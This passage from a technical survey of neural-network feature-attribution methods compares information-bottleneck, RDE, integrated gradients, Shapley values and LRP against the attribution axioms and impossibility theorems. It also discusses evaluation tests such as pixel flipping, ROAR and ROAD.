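The average of the left-hand side is the mutual information, so writing D for the relative entropy gives

I(R; Z) = E[D(P(Z | R) ‖ Q(Z))] − D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)) ≤ E[D(P(Z | R) ‖ Q(Z))]

The bound holds even if the activations are neither Gaussian nor independent, because a poor choice of Q only makes the right-hand side larger. For example, if R is Gaussian and λ is 0.5 for all images, the bound is 0.64 bits and the true value is 0.5 bits.

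For one image, Z is Gaussian given R, and the relative entropy of a single activation r has a closed form. With u = (r − μ)/σ, it is

−log₂(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²u² − 1) / (2 ln 2)

| λ | Bits for an average activation (u = 0) | Bits for an activation two standard deviations away (u = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |

The method chooses a λ for every activation by minimising the classification loss plus β times the total number of bits. To make the heatmap, it adds up the bits over all channels at each position and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Schulz and colleagues either fit λ to each image in ten steps or train another network to predict it, and they recommend the first version because it performs better. This version's highest-scoring pixels were inside the object's bounding box more often than those of the other methods they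 tested.

A value of zero means that λ is zero, so the activation has become pure noise. If the network still recognises the image, it didn't need the information from that position. This is a real guarantee, but a narrow one:

- It applies to the network with noise. Schulz and colleagues point out that the original network may still use the information.
- It requires the noisy network to succeed. A large enough β removes all the information, which gives a map of zeros and a probability of 0 for the correct class.
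- It concerns positions in a hidden layer. Each of them depends on a patch of the image, so information about a pixel can still pass through a neighbouring position.
- It covers all the zeros together. If a photograph contains two dogs, the method may discard either one, though the network might use both.

Values above zero are harder to interpret because the bound applies only to an average over all images. The heatmap shows the relative entropy for one image, which isn't an upper limit on anything in that image.

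Fitting λ to one image also uses the class that the explanation is meant to explain. ResNet-50, one of the networks tested, originally classified 76.0% of the images correctly. With noise fitted at the recommended β, it classified 98.4% correctly, because the noise suppressed evidence for other classes. The network's weights are fixed, so unlike a jointly trained predictor, it can't learn a code. But for an image the network originally misclassified, the map shows what could support the correct class rather than what led to the mistake.

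### Information compared with distortion

Both the information bottleneck and RDE replace part of the signal with noise. Schulz and colleagues note that RDE penalises the size of the mask, while their method penalises the information that passes through it.

Selecting k features is even closer to RDE. Suppose the output is yes or no and stays the same with probability p when the features outside S are random. The distortion is then (1 − p)/2, and the objective in the theorem of Chen and colleagues is log₂(1/p). Both fall as p rises, so minimizing either one selects the same set if both methods fill in the missing features in the same way.

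Mutual information and distortion can disagree when the output is a numerical score. If x₁ and x₂ are fair coin flips and the score is 10x₁ + x₂, each feature provides 1 bit of information about the score. But at the input (1, 1), keeping only x₁ gives a distortion of 0.25, while keeping only x₂ gives 25. Mutual information does not depend on how far apart the four possible scores are. Distortion is therefore the better measure for an insurance premium, where the size of the change matters.

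They also usually fill in missing features differently. Sarpong and Commey write that deciding what it means for a feature to be absent is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods, and it matters just as much here. A selector relies on correlations in the data, as RDE does with realistic fillings. It may therefore select a feature that the network ignores if that feature always equals one that the network uses.

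Averaging over the data matters more in practice than in theory. An ideal selector would make the best choice for every input, which is also the aim of RDE. But a trained selector has limited capacity and may do badly on unusual inputs because they contribute little to the average. RDE searches separately for each input, which is slower but avoids worsening the explanation of one input to improve those of others.

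RDE has no jointly trained predictor that could learn a code, but the shape of its mask can still mislead. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of an all-black image. If the mask keeps the pixels in the shape of a cat and random noise replaces the rest, a black cat appears against the noise, and a classifier may recognise it. The distortion measures whether the score stays the same, so such a mask can produce a false explanation only if the network already gave the black image a high score for "cat".

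## The axioms compared, and what attributions cannot guarantee

Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy all five axioms in the table below, while the other methods each violate at least one. The entries apply to ReLU networks at inputs where the derivatives exist. Integrated gradients and Shapley values use one fixed reference, while gradient×input and LRP use zero. In LRP, the biases keep their share of the relevance. RDE replaces missing features with random values that don't depend on the features it keeps.

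| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity axiom | Dummy axiom | Implementation invariance | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient×input | only without biases | only without biases | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley values | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LRP-0 | only without biases | only without biases | yes | yes | yes |
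| LRP z⁺ | only without biases, for positive scores | only without biases, for positive scores | no | no | no |
| RDE | no | only at low tolerance | yes | yes | no |

Several of these entries differ from the table of axioms in the survey by Sarpong and Commey. The survey lists LRP as complete, but LRP is complete only if it assigns no relevance to the biases. Saturation can also make gradient×input and LRP-0 violate the sensitivity axiom, as with min(1, 2x₁) at x₁ = 1.

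The survey also treats LRP as a single method. One of its tables lists LRP's standard rules as implementation invariant, while another makes the property conditional. Whether LRP is invariant depends on the rule and the activation function. LRP-0 is invariant on ReLU networks because it equals gradient×input there, but it is not invariant with the sigmoid σ. For example, σ(x) and 1 − σ(−x) are the same function, and both equal 0.731 at x = 1, but LRP-0 gives the input 0.731 in the first form and −0.269 in the second.

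The z⁺ rule also violates linearity, which the survey lists as a property of LRP without conditions. For the networks x₁ and x₂ at (1, 0.5), the rule gives (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), so linearity requires (1, −0.5) for x₁ − x₂. The rule instead gives (0.5, 0), because it ignores the negative contribution and passes the whole score of 0.5 to x₁. The rule also violates the dummy axiom, because two neurons that cancel exactly, like the pair added to implementation A earlier, can give relevance to a feature that the function does not depend on.

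RDE can't be linear because f and −f have the same distortion and therefore the same mask, whereas linearity requires their attributions to have opposite signs. It satisfies the dummy axiom because keeping a feature that f ignores never lowers the distortion.

### Why two methods can satisfy every axiom and disagree

Shapley's own theorem seems to rule out a second method, because only the Shapley value satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom together. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which starts with simple games. Each of these games has a team T, and a group earns 1 if it contains every member of T and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives nothing to players outside T, and symmetry and completeness divide the 1 equally among its members. Every other game is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines the rest.

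In the running example with reference (0, 0), the sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2} have values 1, 0.5 and 1. The game is therefore 1 times the game for team {1}, plus 0.5 times the game for team {2}, minus 0.5 times the game for team {1, 2}. This gives x₁ a value of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and x₂ a value of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

The theorem covers only methods that depend solely on the values of the sets, which are the scores at the corners of a box. Integrated gradients also depend on the function inside the box, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. The next table compares the methods at (1, 0.5), above the ceiling, and at (0.2, 0.3), below it.

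| Method | At (1, 0.5), score 1 | At (0.2, 0.3), score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient×input | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.3) |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0) | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.2, 0.3) |
| Shapley values, reference (0, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.2, 0.3) |
| LRP-0, implementations A and B | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.3) |
| LRP z⁺, implementation A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| LRP z⁺, implementation B | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.2, 0.3) |
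| RDE, uniform reference, no distortion allowed | keeps x₁ | keeps both |

Below the ceiling, every method that divides the score gives (0.2, 0.3), except the z⁺ rule on implementation A. There, the output bias is the only positive contribution, so it receives the whole score.

### Agreement on nearly linear functions

This agreement follows from the axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that any attribution with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom must be close to gradient×input when the function is close to linear. The proof expands f around a point x₀, which can be any point:

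f(z) = f(x₀) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x₀) · (zᵢ − x₀ᵢ) + R(z)

Linearity allows us to explain each term separately. The dummy axiom and completeness then give nothing for the constant and credit each one-feature term to its own feature. Together,

φ(f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(R)

When x₀ = x and the reference is zero, the first part is gradient×input. The second part is the attribution of the remainder R, which contains everything the linear approximation leaves out.

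For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with reference (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 1), so the first part adds up to 2 although the score is 1. The remainder is (z₁ − 1)(z₂ − 1), which falls from 1 at the reference to 0 at the input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the remainder an attribution of (−½, −½), so the final attribution is (½, ½). For x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂, which is much closer to linear, the first part is (1.1, 1.1), and adding the remainder's attribution changes it only to (1.05, 1.05).

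To bound the remainder, Taimeskhanov and Garreau restrict the inputs to values between 0 and 1 and write M for the largest curvature of f, measured by its matrix of second derivatives. R can then never exceed dM/2 in size. They also assume that the attribution is Lipschitz in the function, meaning that a change of at most h in f everywhere changes the attribution vector by at most L·h. It follows that

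‖φ(R)‖ ≤ L · d · M / 2

Shapley values with a fixed reference meet this assumption because they are averages of differences between scores, but integrated gradients do not. For example, the function 0.01·sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) never exceeds 0.01 in absolute value, but its derivatives along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are 100 and −100, and so are its attributions. The conclusion still holds for integrated gradients, for a different reason. The gradient can change by at most M per unit of distance, so its average along the line stays close to its value at x, and the length of the remainder is at most M√d/2.

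Neither bound helps much with ReLU networks, whose curvature is infinite at the kinks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose smoothing the network and then reducing the smoothing to zero, but smoothing a kink over a width h leaves a curvature of about 1/h, so the bound grows without limit as h shrinks. At (1, 0.5) the gradient is zero, so the integrated gradients of (2/3, 1/3) consist entirely of the remainder. Expanding around a point below the ceiling instead makes the first part (1, 0.5) and the remainder (−1/3, −1/6). Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that known faults of gradient×input, such as its tendency to highlight edges in photographs, may carry over to every method that satisfies these axioms. This is plausible for nearly linear networks, but the theorem doesn't establish it for other networks.

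Their own framework, which keeps only linearity, defines attributions for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then approximates any continuous function by a sum of these. One choice gives each feature the average score with that feature held fixed and the others varying uniformly. At (1, 0.5) the result is (1, 0.875). But without the other axioms, a feature can get a nonzero attribution even if the function does not depend on it. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ at (1, 1), x₂ gets 0.5 because the average score is part of every attribution.

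### Reading an attribution as evidence

People often take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature's value would raise the score, and a zero attribution to mean that the feature doesn't matter. For example, Ruishan Liu and colleagues studied the rules for admitting patients to cancer trials and concluded from Shapley values near zero that some of them had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

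In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim treat such conclusions as hypothesis tests. The user knows the attribution and wants to know how the score changes when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. These hypotheses fit recourse, where a rejected loan applicant asks which way to change a feature. For a watermark on an X-ray, the hypotheses would be that the score does not depend on the watermark and that it does.

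A test is any rule h that turns an attribution into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers describe its quality:

- Specificity is the probability of not rejecting when the null hypothesis is true, for the model where this probability is lowest.
- Power is the probability of rejecting when the alternative is true, again for the worst model. (Bilodeau and colleagues call this sensitivity, which has nothing to do with the sensitivity axiom.)

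A user who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability 0.3 has a specificity of 0.7 and a power of 0.3. Any such guess gives a sum of 1. The main theorem states that for every complete and linear attribution method and every test,

specificity + power ≤ 1

so no test based on the attribution can guarantee more than guessing does.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around xⱼ, and the reference distribution must put some probability on values in that range more than δ away from xⱼ. One training example outside the neighbourhood is enough, and a black reference image usually is too. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that combine the behaviour in question near xⱼ with suitable linear pieces further away. Large enough ReLU networks meet this assumption because they can represent any piecewise linear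 function.

### The construction

One feature is enough to see how the proof works. Suppose that the input is 0.5, the reference is 0 and δ is 0.1. The following two functions are straight between the listed points:

| Value of the feature | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Second function | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Near the input, the first function rises and the second falls. But each has the same score at the input as at the reference, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 0 for both. A test based only on this attribution rejects with the same probability p for both functions. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and its power at most p, so the two sum to at most 1.

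We can also give the feature any attribution without changing the function's behaviour near the input. For example, lowering the first function's score at the reference from 0.5 to −2.5 gives the feature an attribution of 3. With a reference distribution, the attribution is the score at the input minus the average score over that distribution. The proof works by adjusting the slope of a piece of the function outside the neighbourhood until this difference has the required value.

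For models with many features, the proof uses functions of a single feature or sums of such functions. It therefore needs only a mild form of linearity, in which each feature's attribution in such a sum depends only on that feature's own function. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values satisfy this condition. The proof doesn't cover conditional Shapley values, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them.

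The failure therefore does not depend on interactions between features. Completeness ties the attribution to a difference from the reference, which may not show what happens near the input. The theorem also does not show that the axioms contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy both properties in the theorem.

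### The gradient on the same task

The gradient distinguishes the two functions in the table, since it is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues state that, for a small enough δ, a gradient-based test can determine with certainty whether the score responds to a feature, while complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing.

The first half of this claim holds only if the models share a limit on how close to the input their gradients can change. The proof chooses δ for one function at a time, but power is defined over a whole set of models. If that set contains every piecewise linear function, then for any δ it includes one that is flat very close to the input and rises steeply just before the distance δ. Its gradient at the input is zero, as it is for a constant function, so the gradient test cannot distinguish the two. If every model is linear within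 0.1 of the input, for instance, the gradient test works perfectly for changes up to 0.1, while integrated gradients and Shapley values still fail on the two functions in the table.

### How often the sign is wrong

A worst case could be extremely rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average over a family of simple polynomials:

f(x) = axⁿ − x

The exponent n is at least 2, and a has a standard Gaussian distribution. The paper explains the input x = 1 and assumes that the average of Xⁿ under the reference distribution lies between ½ and 1. It concludes that the attribution and the derivative have opposite signs with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5.

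To check this, write m for the average of Xⁿ and suppose the average of X is zero. Completeness gives an attribution of a(1 − m) − 1, which is positive if a exceeds 1/(1 − m). The derivative at 1 is na − 1, which is positive if a exceeds 1/n. The first threshold is above 2 and the second is at most ½, so the signs disagree whenever a lies between ½ and 2, and therefore with probability at least 0.286. If n = 2 and the reference is 0.9 or −0.9 with equal probability, the signs disagree for 31% of the functions.

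The result depends on the assumption that X averages zero, which appears only in the proof. With a single reference of 0.9 and n = 2, m is still 0.81, but the attribution becomes 0.19a − 0.1. The thresholds are then 0.526 and 0.5, and the signs disagree for less than 1% of the functions. A reference close to the input makes the attribution behave much more like a slope.

### Methods outside the theorem

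The theorem doesn't automatically cover LRP or RDE. It assumes that an attribution depends only on the function f, whereas most LRP rules also depend on how the network computes f, and RDE is neither complete nor linear. Still, neither method is reliable for questions about recourse.

RDE's mask has no sign, so it can't show which way to move a feature. For the z⁺ rule, compare ReLU(x) with

1 + 100·ReLU(x) − 101·ReLU(x)

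Both networks have a score of 0.5 at x = 0.5. The first network's score rises with x and the second's falls, but x gets nearly the same relevance in both (0.50 in the first and 0.49 in the second).

### Completeness against local dependence, and recourse against robustness

Other theorems describe conflicts between properties one might want in an attribution. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Srinivas and Fleuret proved in 2019 that a complete method can't be weakly dependent on the input. For a piecewise linear network, weak dependence means that the attribution depends only on the weights and bias of the input's linear region. The gradient has this property. In the running example, (0.2, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.1) lie in the same region, so a weakly dependent method must give them the same attribution. But their scores are 0.5 and 0.2, so with a fixed reference, completeness requires their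 attributions to have different totals.

Srinivas and Fleuret responded with FullGrad. According to Sarpong and Commey, it accounts for the whole score by adding the contributions of the biases to gradient×input.

Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven proved in 2022 that attributions which always provide recourse can't be robust. A robust attribution changes only slightly when the input does. Suppose a system accepts applicants whose value is at least 1 or at most −1, and applicants can change their value by no more than 1. An applicant at 0.01 must go up and one at −0.01 must go down, so an attribution that shows the right direction is positive for the first and negative for the second. If it is also continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, and an applicant at that point gets no advice despite needing to change.

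Shapley values with a fixed reference face this conflict because they are continuous whenever the network is. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that integrated gradients can jump on ReLU networks, contrary to Sarpong and Commey's table. These jumps don't necessarily occur where the best direction changes. In a related theorem, Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju showed that any method that approximates the network from perturbed inputs will fail to match it in some neighbourhood.

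### Rankings that change when the network is retrained

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May, study rankings of features across many trained models instead of explanations of one decision. They rank features by their overall importance in a model, such as the average size of their Shapley values over a dataset, and consider three requirements:

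- A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it more importance.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- A complete ranking decides every pair of features. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom.)

If two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can meet all three requirements. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. One training run may produce the network f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and another f(x₁, x₂) = x₂. The two networks make the same predictions on all real data, but a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for the first network and x₂ first for the second, so it can't be stable.

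The proof takes four lines, and Caraker and colleagues have checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The result is unsurprising, since it amounts to saying that one ranking can't describe two models that differ. It matters when someone uses one model's ranking to draw conclusions about the data. It is no objection to explaining a single network, because an attribution should follow the network that made the decision. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their remedy is to average the importance values over at least 25 retrained models and accept ties between features that the data can't separate.

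### Do trained networks escape the worst case?

An obvious objection to the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is that training doesn't produce arbitrary functions. They tested this objection on eight datasets. Five contained tabular data on wine, credit applications, chess positions, bacterial proteins and the age of abalones, and three were the image collections MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained each network's predictions on the same 20 test examples.

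To find the correct answers, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and kept the others fixed. For recourse, they checked whether the average score was higher after an increase or a decrease. For spurious features, they checked whether the score varied more than in 80% of comparable cases. They then tried to predict these answers from the signed attribution for recourse and its absolute value for spurious features, using 40 different thresholds. For images, they tested ten randomly chosen pixels.

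Bilodeau and colleagues found that Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. On some of the tabular tasks, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better. (LIME fits a linear model to the scores at random points near the input.) On the images, every method did about as well as guessing, so the image results don't show a weakness specific to complete and linear methods. A change in one pixel may also affect the score too little for any of these methods to detect.

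The recourse results have another weakness. For a linear network with weight wᵢ, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

where x′ᵢ is the reference value or its average. If the feature is below its reference, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope. In the tabular experiments, the zero reference was the mean of the data, so many features were below it. A test that reads a positive attribution as "increase this feature" can then do little better than guessing even when the network is perfectly linear. Dividing by xᵢ − x′ᵢ would recover the slope.

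Bilodeau and colleagues also tried a reference with every feature at its minimum, where this reversal can't happen, and integrated gradients generally did better. They attribute the difference to the general importance of the reference, but the reversed signs probably explain part of it. Their test reflects how people use attributions in practice, so the experiments are good evidence against that use, but weaker evidence that the attributions contain no usable information about the network.

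The theorem itself survives this objection. The two functions in the construction have the same input and the same reference, so dividing by xᵢ − x′ᵢ doesn't separate them. Avoiding the worst case requires some knowledge of how quickly the network's slope can change. For integrated gradients, φᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is the average slope along the line from the reference. If the curvature is at most M, it differs from the slope at the input by no more than

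M · ‖x − x′‖ / 2

An average slope larger than this limit must have the correct sign. For x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂ at (1, 1), both average slopes are 1.05 and the limit is 0.07, so both signs are correct. For a ReLU network, M is infinite, and for a large smooth network, a guaranteed value of M may be far too high to be useful.

A user with a precisely defined task can often do without the attribution. To find out whether a score responds to a feature, the user can change the feature and run the network again. If the score can change by at most 1 per unit of the feature, and it moves by 0.01 somewhere within the next 0.05 units, it must differ from its original value on a stretch of at least 0.01 units, a fifth of the interval. Testing the network at eleven random points in this interval detects such a change with a probability of more than 90%, without false positives.

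Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that a power above 90% requires about 20,000 evaluations. This is feasible for one watermark, but not for every possible group of pixels in a photograph.

Other tasks involve a comparison with a reference rather than small changes. A customer may ask why their insurance premium is 200 euros higher than a standard customer's, and how much of the difference comes from their age and how much from their address. Here the reference is part of the question, and the customer needs completeness. The theorem does not prevent an answer, but if the address's share is 50 euros, the customer should not conclude that moving a short distance would lower the premium.

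## Experimental comparisons: removing inputs and testing against known answers

Bilodeau and colleagues checked attributions by changing one feature and running the network again. A removal test checks a whole ranking by deleting features in order of attribution, most relevant first, and recording the score after each deletion. With a good ranking, the score falls quickly.

In the running example at (1, 0.5), suppose that deleting a feature sets it to 0. Deleting x₁ first lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, and then deleting x₂ lowers it to 0. Deleting x₂ first leaves the score at 1 until x₁ is also deleted, so rankings that put x₁ first do better. The test uses only the order of the features, so the integrated gradients (2/3, 1/3) and the Shapley values (0.75, 0.25) get the same result, and the sum of the attributions doesn't affect it.

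### Pixel flipping

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed the best-known version for images, usually called pixel flipping. (The journal version appeared in 2017.) They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, sorted the squares by relevance and replaced them one at a time with random colours. Their measure is the average drop in the score over L replacements, known as the area over the perturbation curve:

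AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ (f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k = 0, …, L

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements. In the running example this gives (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5 if x₁ goes first and (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.33 if x₂ does.

They used 5,040 images each from ILSVRC2012, which mostly shows objects, and from SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. They replaced 100 squares in each image, or 15.7% of the picture, and repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance. The comparison included sensitivity analysis, LRP-ε, LRP-αβ, a random order, and deconvolution, an older method that sends a signal backward through the network and discards negative values at each ReLU.

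LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, with LRP-ε slightly ahead of LRP-αβ. Deconvolution came next and sensitivity analysis last. On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than the random order.

Some of this gap arises because LRP ranks squares that support the class above squares that count against it, while the sensitivity maps contain only the size of each derivative. A square that lowers the score can so rank near the top of a sensitivity map, and replacing it may raise the score. LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 should also be close to gradient×input on these ReLU networks. The experiment is therefore good evidence against ranking pixels by the size of the gradient, but it doesn't show that LRP is better than other methods that divide the score, because it didn't include any.

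The ranking of the two LRP rules doesn't hold for every network either. In Gibaru and Nyiri's 2026 removal test on VGG-16, LRP-αβ did far better than LRP-0. VGG-16 is deeper than the networks in the 2015 comparison, so its gradients may be more erratic. The 2015 comparison also included ε = 100, which suppresses much of the noise that affects LRP-0.

Samek and colleagues also compared the heatmaps' compressed file sizes, since a map with less noise compresses better. As JPEG files, the LRP maps averaged 13 to 14 kilobytes and the sensitivity maps 22 to 25. File size can't replace the removal test, though, because a blank map would compress best.

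As one network trained on CIFAR-10, the AOPC rose along with the network's accuracy. The AOPC therefore depends on the network as well as the explanation method, so comparisons between methods are only meaningful on the same network.

### Restoring pixels instead of removing them

In 2019, Macdonald and colleagues reversed the procedure to test RDE. They started with a completely random image, restored the original pixels in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the distortion fell. They compared RDE with LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, sensitivity analysis, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, SHAP and LIME. They used 50 images from each dataset, five per class, with 512 random fillings per image for MNIST and 64 for STL-10. The networks had an accuracy of 99% on MNIST and 93.5% on STL-10.

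RDE's distortion fell fastest on MNIST. On STL-10 it fell fastest when few pixels had been restored, but other methods had lower distortion once more of the image was restored. Macdonald and colleagues had expected this, because RDE gives high values to a few pixels and isn't designed to rank the rest.

The test favours RDE because it measures almost exactly what RDE minimises. They acknowledge that it approximates the rate-distortion function, which none of the other methods tries to minimise. The MNIST result is still informative about the algorithm, because the hardness theorems leave open whether a heuristic can find small sufficient sets in practice, and here RDE found smaller ones than seven other methods did. The result doesn't show that RDE gives better explanations to someone who wants to divide the score among the inputs or know how the score responds to changes.

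Restoring and removing features can also favour different rankings. Suppose the score is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ and x₄ are both 1, and all four are 1 in the input. A ranking has to start with one feature from each pair, such as x₁ and x₃, to bring the score to 0 with the fewest deletions. It has to start with a complete pair, such as x₁ and x₂, to bring the score back to 1 with the fewest restorations, so no ranking is best at both.

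### Inputs unlike the training data

Replacing a hundred squares of a photograph with coloured noise produces an image unlike any in the training data. The network's score may fall for that reason, even if the replaced squares contained nothing important. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) raises this objection to removal tests in general.

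The SUN397 result illustrates the problem. The same network, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes, and sensitivity analysis at first did clearly better than the random order on the MIT Places images. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to SUN397 images being too far from the network's training data for its derivatives to be reliable. But replacing squares with noise moves every image away from the training data, including those from MIT Places.

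The earlier network x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) is an extreme case. Replacing x₁ with 0 at (1, 1) changes the score from 1 to −100, but the resulting input (0, 1) never occurs because the two features are always equal in the data.

Higgs and colleagues make the same point about weather models. Temperature, pressure and wind depend on each other, so changing one alone produces a state the atmosphere can't be in. They suggest changing physically connected groups of variables together. This makes the altered inputs more realistic, but the test can no longer rank the variables within a group.

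### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues responded to the objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset and then trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with these gaps, if its accuracy is low, the deleted pixels must have contained useful information. The researchers trained five networks for each method and each percentage of deleted pixels, because accuracy varies between training runs.

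They first tried the test on artificial data in which they knew the informative features. When they removed the informative features last, accuracy after retraining stayed the same until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear. Without retraining, accuracy fell earlier, even though the features removed by then were uninformative.

On photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random order. The only methods that clearly did better were SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients across those copies.

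Integrated gradients did poorly in the test in two later studies on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found this even though the method satisfies completeness and the sensitivity axiom. The paper's own pruning-based methods did best, together with Grad-CAM. Comparing eight methods took 120 training runs, which would be too much computation for a large dataset. In the *Fine-Grained* study of 2021, the retrained networks kept their accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed using rankings from integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values.

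Integrated gradients may still have chosen pixels that the original network used. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the test measures newly trained networks instead of the one being explained. In the earlier example, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and the network computes x₁, a correct attribution gives all the credit to x₁. If we delete x₁ and retrain, the new network uses x₂ and is just as accurate, so the correct attribution appears worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is removed.

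In photographs, neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. If a map has scattered bright dots, the test deletes isolated pixels, and the new network can recover most of what they showed from the pixels around them. This is much harder with a smooth map, because the test deletes whole patches. The *Fine-Grained* study found direct evidence of this effect. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the study's own method, but the difference nearly vanished when that method's maps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps.

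### Information in the shape of the gap

Retraining also creates a problem similar to that of jointly trained selectors, which can encode the answer in their choice of inputs. Suppose one class of images has an object on the left and the other has the same object on the right. A perfect map marks the object, and the test replaces it with a grey patch. The retrained network can then use the patch's position to tell the classes apart. Its accuracy stays at 100%, so the perfect map appears useless.

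Rong and colleagues, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), express this with mutual information. If C is the class, M the set of deleted pixels and x̃ the altered image, then

I(x̃; C) = I(x̃; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x̃)

Retraining measures the left-hand side. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the gap, and the third is the part of that information that someone who sees only the altered image can't recover. In the example with the grey patch, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so the retrained network gets the full bit from the patch. If the filling makes the gap invisible, the terms are 0, 1 and 1 bits, and the network gets no information.

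Their solution, remove and debias (ROAD), fills each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus some noise, which makes the gap hard to detect. With ROAD, different versions of the removal test agreed better with each other. ROAD also needs no retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this filling method works only for images, since it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. ROAD also doesn't remove the bias towards blurry maps, which *On Pitfalls* found in both tests.

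Researchers still use ROAD to test new methods. In May 2026, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* applied it to three ImageNet classifiers, measuring the gap between the results of removing the least relevant pixels first and removing the most relevant first. The paper's new variant of integrated gradients had the largest gap for all three classifiers, and the results hardly varied between random seeds. It also did well on measures of whether the maps covered the right object. As with LRP in 2015 and RDE in 2019, the people who proposed the winning method ran the comparison, which leaves room for favourable choices of data and settings.

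### Functions with known sufficient sets

We need these tests because we don't know the correct explanation. For small yes/no functions, we can at least calculate which features guarantee the output. For example, *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) lists the prime-implicant explanations for all 16 possible applicants in an admissions classifier with four features.

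*Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard* (Macdonald, 2020) compares explanation methods on a neural network that implements a yes/no function with known prime implicants. It examines which methods highlight the features in those prime implicants.

The earlier function "(x₁ and x₂) or not x₃", which Wäldchen and colleagues also write as a ReLU network, is small enough to try this by hand. One way to write it is

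1 − ReLU(x₃ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1))

At the input (1, 1, 1), the only prime implicant is {x₁, x₂}. The gradient doesn't exist at this corner, but several other methods give a result:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Shapley values, reference (0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.667 |
| Shapley values, fair coin flips | 0.292 | 0.292 | −0.208 |
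| LRP z⁺ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RDE, no distortion allowed | kept | kept | not kept |

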